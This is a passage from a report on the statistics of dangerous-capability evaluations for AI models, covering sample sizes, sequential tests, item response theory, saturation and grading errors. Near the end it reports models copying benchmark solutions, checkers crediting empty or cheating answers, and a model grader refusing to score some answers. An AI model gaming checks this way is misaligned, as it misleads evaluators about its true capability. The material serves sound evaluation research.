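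A developer also has to decide what to do if the model succeeds once or twice. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) checks a claim of absence with an exact one-sided test. The developer chooses a success rate that would be too high, and concludes that the model's true rate is lower only if a model with the chosen rate would have a 5% chance or less of succeeding that few times or fewer. The test is exact because it calculates this chance from the binomial distribution instead of approximating it with a bell curve. The three versions below are for a developer that wants to rule out a rate of 10%.

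| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |

All three versions limit false negatives to 5%. The shortest one produces far more false positives, because a model with a true success rate of 2% will often succeed once by luck.

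A developer must choose one row before testing. Suppose it plans 29 runs, sees a success, extends the test to 46, sees another, and extends it to 61. This gives a model with a true success rate of 10% three chances to pass, which raises its chance of being cleared from about 5% to about 9%. *CELEUS* (2026) warns more generally that ordinary confidence intervals can become invalid if testers keep updating them and use them to decide when to stop.

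### Stopping early

Developers can stop early without this problem if they use a sequential test, a method designed for repeated checking. In the best-known kind, the sequential probability ratio test, the developer updates a ratio after each run that compares how likely the results so far would be under two possible success rates. To rule out a rate of 10% for a model it believes is closer to 2%, the developer starts the ratio at 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.90 after each failure and by 0.02/0.10 after each success. If the ratio reaches 20, the developer concludes that the true rate is below 10%.

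Showing that the ability is absent takes 36 runs if the model never succeeds. With one success it takes 56, because a success divides the ratio by five and it takes about 19 more failures to bring the ratio back up. The full procedure also sets a lower limit on the ratio, and the developer stops trying to show that the ability is absent if the ratio falls that far.

The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the true rate is 10% or more, the ratio's expected value never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same principle for audits in which the tester also chooses each new item based on earlier results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average than a fixed one when the ability is absent. The saving matters most for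 long agent tasks, where each run can be expensive.

### Testing many abilities at once

A 5% chance of error applies to one claim. If a developer tests 20 abilities that a model does have, each with a success rate just at the level the developer wants to rule out, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe, divides the permitted error by the number of abilities, so each of the 20 tests is allowed a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the developer would then need 597 runs per ability without a success, up from 299.

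The Simes correction is less strict. For each ability, the developer calculates the probability of seeing so few successes if the ability were present, then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest. It is enough for the smallest to be below 0.25%, or the second smallest below 0.5%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. On its own, though, meeting one of these conditions shows only that at least one of the abilities is absent. The correction also requires the tests to be independent, or related in certain ways.

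Correcting for the number of tests is not always necessary. If a developer releases a model with weaker safeguards only when all 20 tests show absence, a wrong release requires an error on every tested ability the model has, and the chance of this is at most 5% even without a correction. But if each ability has its own safeguards, as biology and cyberattack abilities do, the developer is making separate claims and should correct for their number.

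### What published evaluations can support

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data from several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability was absent. They found that these evaluations were underpowered, with too few runs to support the success rates implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that seven of eight public safety test suites have enough prompts to detect a 1% rate of harmful answers, but none has enough to detect a rate of 0.1%. If a model's true rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers, and so wrongly certifying the model, below 5%. At 0.1% it needs 2,995, and the largest suite has 2,100. Most of these suites test whether a model produces harmful answers, which depends on its refusals as well as its abilities, but the same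 calculation applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. Kaur assumed the two rates and did not measure them, so the result describes the size of the suites and is weak evidence about any particular model.

Comparing models' harm rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. The eight suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect that fall.

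Kaur also shows how a few good trials can provide more evidence than thousands of weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of models that have an ability and 10% of those that don't. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine, so someone who started with a probability of 50% should lower it to 10%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of models without the ability, a failure should lower the probability only to 40%. To estimate the success rate on models with the ability, developers need to try the same procedure on a model they know has it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

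Evaluators can easily overstate the number of trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the last answer, has run one campaign, which should count as one trial. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts, but it had collected five answers per prompt. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the rate per prompt from this but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user would experience.

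### Test items and real tasks

All these calculations treat the test items as a random sample from a larger collection, but nobody draws them at random from the tasks a real attacker would face. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, using a cybersecurity example. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, one can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. But real tasks do not come from that set, and the model might do much better on them.

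No number of items can make up for a test whose items are unrepresentative. In Kaur's mathematical version of this point, a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on the harm rate in another setting unless the developer can defend an assumption that links the two. Sampling error still matters, because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of items, and unrepresentative items add further uncertainty. A test that cannot tell 75% from 80% with a perfect random sample of items will not do so with a poor one.

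NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider universe of similar questions. Enough repeated runs will make benchmark accuracy as precise as anyone wants, because its only uncertainty comes from randomness between runs. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Capability thresholds concern a model's effect in the world, so a developer needs at least generalized accuracy.

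Developers can make the assumption easier to defend by writing down the range of tasks that a threat scenario involves, having specialists produce items across that range, and reporting scores separately for each part. They can also repeat the test with a different scoring method or different model settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains that using more items, prompts and runs averages out the random differences between them, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method. To see that effect, testers have to change the choice and report how much the score changes.

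Test sensitivity matters most when a model is just past the threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) consider a developer that estimates how dangerous a model is from the most dangerous ability found in testing. The paper assumes that tests can miss abilities but never detect ones the model lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where d is how far past the threshold the model is and r is how sensitive the tests are in that range. With r set at 2, the developer would notice the crossing 86% of the time if the model were one unit past the threshold, but only 18% of the time if it were a tenth of a unit past.

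## Whether the questions are hard enough to separate models at the line

A test with hundreds of items can still fail to separate models near a capability threshold if nearly all the items are too easy or too hard for them. Suppose a model just below the threshold and a model just above it take a 500-item test. Both solve the same 480 items and fail the same 15, so only five items can tell them apart. The standard error of a score shrinks as the score approaches 100%, so a test can look most precise when it can barely separate models.

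### Items and models on one scale

Item response theory, which researchers developed for exams, places the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale. In its widely used two-parameter version, the chance that a model solves an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. The steepness of the item, *a*, determines how quickly *P* rises with ability. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model three units above solves it 95%. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only the distances between abilities and difficulties matter. Psychometricians call *a* the item's discrimination, but a test full of steep items can still separate models poorly at a threshold if the items' difficulties are too far from it.

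An item is informative if a small change in ability would change the expected result noticeably relative to the result's randomness. P changes with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and a single result has variance P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of the rate divided by the variance, which is a²P(1 − P). The test's information is the sum over all its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

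On a test of 50 equally difficult items with discrimination a = 1, a model whose ability matches that difficulty gets 0.25 units of information from each item, for a total of 12.5 and a standard error of 0.28. For a model three units above that difficulty, each item contributes 0.045, for a total of about 2.3 and a standard error of 0.67. The developer would need 277 such items to bring the standard error back down to 0.28.

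| Distance between model and items (units) | Success rate if the model is above | Success rate if the model is below | Standard error with 50 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.28 | 50 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.32 | 64 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.44 | 119 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.67 | 277 |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 1.06 | 708 |

Questions that are too easy make wrong verdicts much more common. Suppose one model is half a unit below the threshold and another is half a unit above it. If the difficulty of the 50 questions matches the threshold and the pass mark is 25 correct answers, the weaker model passes about 5% of the time and the stronger one fails about 3% of the time. If the questions are three units too easy, a model exactly at the threshold averages 47.6 correct answers, so the developer sets the pass mark at 48. The weaker model then passes 26%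 of the time and the stronger one fails 18% of the time.

Placement matters more when the items are steeper. With a = 2, the standard error is 0.14 for a model that matches the items and 1.42 for a model three units away. The gentler items give less than half that error at the same distance.

All of this assumes that a single ability determines the results. If CB-2 needs separate pass marks for strategy and technical detail, each needs its own scale.

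### Tests that every model fails

The table is symmetrical, so a test loses as much precision when its items are too hard as when they are too easy. A model that improves from four units below the items' difficulty to three units below has gained as much ability as one whose success rate improves from 27% to 50%. On a 50-item test, though, the first model's expected number of successes rises only from about one to a little over two. A developer watching for early signs of a dangerous ability could easily mistake this increase for luck.

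Multiple-choice tests do even worse at the bottom of the scale, because weak models can guess. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a three-parameter model that allows for this by adding a minimum success rate, c:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

If a model guesses blindly among four answer options, its chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. For a model whose ability is three units below the difficulty of the 50 items, the standard error then rises from 0.67 to about 1.9, because most of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

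### Where Humanity's Last Exam is precise

Very hard questions do not guarantee precision for the strongest models. Humanity's Last Exam is a general academic test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who had to submit questions that the models of the time could not reliably answer. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (July 2026), Sharma, Nadela and Matteson examined the test's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions. They tested 37 models and kept the 29 that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so those questions could not separate them. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428, on which the average success rate was 17%.

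These questions gave the most information about models with an ability near −0.35, where most of the models were, and much less above zero, where only the two or three strongest were. Engineering questions had 69% of their information above zero, compared with about 42% for mathematics, but there were only 18 engineering questions. A test with a low average score can therefore still mostly separate middling models from weak ones.

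The position of the peak is approximate, because it moved when the researchers restarted the fit from different random values. They also could not use the 85 questions that every model failed. A stronger model might solve some of these questions, which would then provide information at the top of the scale. The study is good evidence that the exam separated the best of these 29 models poorly, but weaker evidence about how well it would separate their successors.

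### A few items can carry a long test

Items also differ greatly in steepness. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (June 2026). One was WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology knowledge associated with bioweapons risk. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists WMDP among its biological and chemical tests.

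The researchers measured how much the questions varied in steepness by dividing the standard deviation of steepness by its mean. The result ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafety, a set of 100 prompts, to 0.97 on WMDP-Bio, which they had given to 29 models. Most WMDP-Bio questions hardly separated the models, while a few separated them sharply. The study scored safe behaviour, so a correct answer to WMDP-Bio counted as unsafe. This reverses the direction of the ability scale but does not change how steep the questions are.

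A made-up test of 1,000 items shows what this much variation can mean. If 100 items have a steepness of 2 and the other 900 have a steepness of 0.35, the ratio is 0.96. When every item's difficulty matches the model's ability, the 100 steep items provide 78% of the information. If those items are three units too easy for a model at the threshold, nearly all of that 78% disappears, even though the test still has 1,000 items. Spagliardi and colleagues studied how well the benchmarks rank models, so their results do not show how difficult the steep WMDP-Bio questions are relative to any developer's threshold.

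### What a saturated test can still show

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The paper compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

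The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers counted benchmark items. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark with 1,000 items counted as having about 32. When they used the full number, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category out of five. Their index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can rate a benchmark as saturated when scores have only stagnated.

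A saturated test still gives a lower limit on ability. If a model solves all 50 items in the earlier example, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 94%, which puts its ability at least 2.8 units above the items' difficulty. The test gives no upper limit, because a model ten units above that difficulty would also get a perfect score.

If the capability threshold is two units above the items, passing all 50 is strong evidence that the model has crossed it. If the threshold is five units above, the model could be on either side. A saturated test can therefore support a lower limit on a model's capability, but not an upper limit. Failing all 50 items gives only an upper limit, because the model is at least 2.8 units below them but may be much further below.

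In Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved every challenge on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so their scores could not separate them. On a harder test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 15.2%, according to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

Anthropic called the Mythos 5.1 influence-campaign result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. Saturation was no reason to doubt that the model had reached the pass mark if the mark was in the right place. If even a top score showed less capability than the threshold requires, a pass would prove little, but then the pass mark was too low from the start. The test's use of simulated targets is a better reason for doubt.

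Developers most need unsaturated tests when they want to say that a model is below a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its biological and cyber tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out the Critical level. The tests can rule it out only if a model at that level would score clearly higher than GPT-5.5 did. Without such tests, developers turn to other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated in February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

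Saturation is harmless if only models well above the threshold score near 100%, because the test still classifies them correctly. It is a problem when models below the threshold also score that high.

### Writing items for the threshold

The most direct fix is to write questions that a model at the threshold would solve about half the time. Writing and checking these questions takes specialists. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can do this work. They assume this rising cost in their economic model rather than measure it. Their supporting data on pay for expert evaluators come from micro1, a company that supplies such work.

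Esposito and Zhang focus on ranking the best models, which requires new items each time those models improve. A fixed threshold is less demanding, because a good set of items for it can remain useful for years. Deciding how difficult the items should be is harder, because a model's skills can be so uneven. If the items are two units too hard, a model at the threshold will solve only 12% of them, and the developer may be reassured by the low score.

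Keeping the questions private may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four were private. Larger benchmarks and expert-curated ones were less saturated, though the expert-curated ones also tended to be newer.

### Giving credit for partial progress

A developer can also divide a long task into milestones and record how far the model gets. Suppose a model's ability is three units below the difficulty of the full task. Scoring only complete success gives an information value of 0.045. Adding three milestones that are one, two and three units easier than the full task would raise this to about 0.60, or 13 times as much, if the results were independent.

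Milestone results will not be independent, because a model that fails an early step may never reach the later ones, so the real gain will be smaller. Milestones also help mainly to separate models at the bottom of the scale, and they don't help separate models that already complete the task. Partial progress doesn't necessarily mean that success is near. A model might complete nine steps out of ten and remain stuck on the tenth for years if that step requires the scarce expertise. The developer therefore needs to report complete successes separately.

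Recording the probability a model assigns to the correct answer also gives more information per item than a pass or fail. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) simulated a group of 100 models scored only as right or wrong. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of item difficulty and steepness slightly more than adding 100 right-or-wrong models. The researchers chose how noisy the probabilities would be, so the gain may differ in practice. Many commercial developers do not release these probabilities, and there is no simple equivalent for models that reason at length before answering.

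### Choosing items as the test goes on

In adaptive testing, a program estimates the model's ability, gives it the unused item that is most informative at that ability, and updates the estimate, repeating until it has used its budget of items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated each item's difficulty and steepness from 102 models, then tested six others at many points during their training. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, their method used one fiftieth of the items and gave steadier results than random selection. Those results also better predicted the models' ranks on a related test.

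Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same method to WMDP-Bio. The model ranking from 78 adaptively chosen questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the full test's ranking, compared with 0.86 for 78 random questions. The advantage often disappears as tests get longer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. On three of them, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight.

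Adaptive testing can only choose from the items in a collection, so it will not help much if every item is three units too easy. The usual procedure selects items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, which is right for estimating that ability. To judge whether a model has crossed one threshold, the program should instead choose the items that give the most information at that threshold.

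Different models face different items, so their raw percentages are no longer comparable. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products, some facing mostly easy attacks and others mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of only 0.81 with the true order, while the two-parameter model recovered the order exactly. Kang had generated the data from that same model, so the model would probably do less well on real results.

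### Too few models to fit the items on

All these uses of item response theory depend on estimates of how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Exam boards estimate these from thousands of candidates, but AI researchers have only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same model again makes its results less noisy but does not increase the number of distinct models.

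With few models, chance can make an item look far better at separating them than it is. If the stronger models all happen to solve an item and the weaker ones all fail it, the best-fitting steepness is infinite. Depending on the starting values, 14% to 26% of the items that Sharma and colleagues studied went above a steepness of 5, where the researchers capped them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates are. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 steepest items using one half, and re-estimated their steepness using the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated steepness on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. But they had up to 192 models, far more than any developer has near a dangerous capability threshold.

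The shortage is worst for the items that matter most. If no model has solved an item, we can tell from the data that it is hard, but not how hard. This is the case for the 85 questions that Sharma and colleagues set aside. A developer can measure how hard an item is for models at the threshold only once some models are close to that threshold. Testing many versions of one model does not fully solve this, because related models, like questions based on one source, provide less information than unrelated ones.

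Human experts' results on the same items can provide a first estimate of how hard each item is, but the developer then has to check that the same items are hard for people and models. Even without a fitted difficulty scale, a developer could publish several models' results on each item. Outsiders could then count the items that weaker models fail and stronger ones solve.

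## Errors in grading and in the answer key

The calculations so far assume perfect grading. People, programs and models all make grading mistakes, and even a fairly good grader can put the model being tested on the wrong side of a pass mark. An error in the answer key can do the same.

### How grading errors shift a score

A grader's sensitivity is the share of successful answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of failed answers it rejects. If a model's true success rate is p, the grader correctly accepts a share p × sensitivity of all answers and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Together these make up the score the developer sees:

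observed score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of successful answers and rejects 90% of failed ones, and the model's true score is 80%. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 72 of the 80 successes and 2 of the 20 failures, so the observed score is 74%. At these rates, a true score of p gives an observed score of 0.1 + 0.8p, so the difference between any two models' scores shrinks by a fifth.

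| True score | 0% | 12.5% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 74% | 80% | 90% |

If the pass mark is 80%, a model needs a true score of 87.5% to reach it, so models with true scores between 80% and 87.5% will usually be false negatives. Low pass marks produce false positives instead. A true score of 12.5% is enough to reach a mark of 20%, and a model that never succeeds appears to succeed one time in ten.

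Adding items does not remove this error, because it only reduces the random variation around 74%. With 10,000 items, the usual 95% interval would run from about 73% to 75%, which looks precise but excludes the true score. The UK government's *Best Practices for Evaluations* gives the same warning about error bars on scores from model graders. Grading errors also increase the number of items a developer needs. To distinguish a true score of 75% from one of 80%, the developer must now distinguish measured scores of 70% and 74%. That takes about 970 items instead of 530, even if the developer knows both error rates and adjusts the pass mark to match.

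### Correcting the score with a hand-graded sample

A developer that knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. Experts grade a sample of answers, and the developer estimates the two rates by comparing the experts' grades with the model grader's.

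Because these rates are estimates, they add uncertainty to the corrected score. Its variance is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

where o is the observed score on n answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the hand-graded sample. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and approaches zero as the grader gets closer to guessing, which makes the variance grow rapidly.

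Suppose the grader marks 500 answers, and experts hand-grade another 100 from the same model, of which 80 are successes.

| Method | Expected result | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader on 500 answers | 80% | 1.8 |
| Imperfect grader on 500 answers, uncorrected | 74% | 2.0 |
| Corrected, with both rates known exactly | 80% | 2.5 |
| Corrected, with both rates estimated from the 100 hand grades | 80% | 4.5 |
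| The 100 hand grades alone | 80% | 4.0 |
| PPI++, which combines the hand grades with the grader's marks | 80% | 3.0 |

Here the standard correction is less precise than ignoring the grader and using the hand grades alone. PPI++ does better by starting from the average of the hand grades and adjusting it by part of the difference between the grader's average on the 500 answers and its average on the 100 graded by hand. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with the standard correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. None of the seven model graders they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat hand grades alone, even with unlimited answers to mark. On another benchmark, a small model was accurate enough.

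The hand-graded answers used to estimate a grader's error rates should come from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured sensitivity + specificity − 1 for two model graders on biology questions. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's, which is barely better than guessing. Reusing one model's error rates for the other produced a confident comparison in the wrong direction. The models in this study were far weaker than the best current ones, but the problem could also affect a good grader. If a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, a grader's specificity might drop from 90% to 80%. A developer still using the old rates would then correct a true score of 78% to about 81%, enough to pass an 80% threshold.

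### How well model graders agree with experts

On research tasks, the best model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation with the experts was 0.43. Agreement was lowest on soundness for both the experts and the models, and soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. This is a concern for dangerous capability evaluations, where the grader often has to judge whether a plan would work.

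In biology, *LabCompiler* (2026) compared model graders with eight experts on laboratory protocol tasks. Two experts graded each sampled answer without knowing which model had written it or how the model graders had scored it. The average scores from experts and model graders differed by less than two percentage points on every task. However, averages can be close even when many individual grades are wrong. The grader in the earlier example misjudges a tenth of the answers from a model with a true score of 50%, but still gets the average exactly right. For a model with a true score of 80%, its average would be six points too low.

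Results on difficult biomedical answers are less encouraging. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared how two biotechnology students and two model graders judged 100 answers, which were deliberately chosen to include many hard cases. One model grader had very low agreement with both students on the main verdict. Agreement would probably have been higher on typical answers, but the choice of grader clearly matters.

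Model graders can also refuse to grade some answers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tested model graders for evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. The graders agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. Counting such answers as failures could make the score too low, while leaving them out could exclude some of the most dangerous answers.

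Model graders also don't all err in the same direction. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), every model that graded research plans was too lenient, but the graders in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than experts about whether a plan met each requirement. Partial credit makes model graders agree less with human graders. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement on research reports was about 20 percentage points higher when graders could only choose between yes and no. Scoring milestones has this drawback unless each milestone has its own yes-or-no criterion.

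Developers often grade their own models with another model from the same family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour their own family when they grade against a written rubric.

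*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of own-family bias among its three model graders. It compared failure rates across model families without separating bias from real differences in quality, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In a dangerous capability evaluation, this bias would make the developer's model look more capable than it is, which would tend to cause false positives rather than false negatives.

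### What a panel of experts can tell

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict. This can be misleading when most answers deserve the same verdict. If two experts each accept 90% of answers at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

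Suppose the experts agree on 90% of answers. If each accepts 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each accepts half, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.80. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, two models agreed with the expert majority on similar shares of overall preferences, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

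Agreement statistics can differ widely for the same ratings. For three clinicians in *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), exact agreement was 86.9%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.90.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that three experts reached consensus on 92% of multiple-choice questions about biology papers, yet alpha was only 0.34. The paper argues that alpha is too sensitive to a single differing answer when there are so few raters. But it counted two matching answers out of three as consensus, which three people guessing at random among four options would reach about 62% of the time.

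Agreement statistics also do not show how far a panel's average might be from the average of all qualified experts. Suppose experts rate a model's help on a five-point scale, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The intervals below use the t-distribution to account for the uncertainty in estimating that standard deviation from a small panel.

| Experts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around the average |
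|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | ± 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.45 | ± 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.32 | ± 0.7 |

Three experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons. With so few raters, the interval around an average rating of 3 covers the whole scale. Having the same three rate more answers would not show whether they are stricter than other experts.

Averaging experts' scores works better for ranking answers. If individual experts' scores correlate at 0.57, as in *InsightPro*, the average of three experts' scores would have a reliability of 0.80 and the average of ten would have 0.93, where 1 means no random error. *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal answers, found a reliability of 0.84 for pooled scores, even though the highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 24 points on average.

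These figures depend on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose an individual expert's errors and the quality of the answers both have a variance of 100. Averaging five experts' scores cuts the error variance to 20, so the average has a reliability of 100/(100 + 20), or 0.83. If all the answers are near the pass mark and their quality has a variance of only 10, the reliability drops to 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33.

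### When automatic checks reject good work or accept bad work

A program can check whether an answer matches the key, whether code passes a set of tests, or whether an agent has obtained a hidden file. It applies the same rule every time, so any error in the rule affects every model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents. Seven had faults in how they checked results, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible goals.

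An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on an airline customer-service test, beating an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible to fulfil, and the checker counted doing nothing as success. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its checks missed faulty code. Fixing the faults that Zhu and colleagues identified in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced its overestimate by 33 points. Running an agent that does nothing can quickly reveal some of these faults, because any success it gets is suspicious.

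Checks can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-task programming benchmark that the company had used to track autonomy under its Preparedness Framework. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features the task had not mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, a perfect model would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. One of OpenAI's models had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which OpenAI saw as a sign that the model had seen the solutions during training.

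OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 faulty tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. Even by the lower count, only about 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best models, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers saw as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

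An audit that covers only failed tasks will mostly find errors that lower scores, so developers need to audit successes too. They also have to decide whether to count cheating as success, which can change a model's measured time horizon (the length of task it can complete). A test that works as intended may still measure the wrong thing, as Anthropic came to suspect of its DNA-screening test.

### Wrong answers in the key

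In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them (95% interval about 25% to 33%). Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in *Humanity's Last Exam* with their own check, which put the figure at 18%, or 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. At any of these rates, the answer key was wrong or disputed often enough to affect a verdict near a pass mark.

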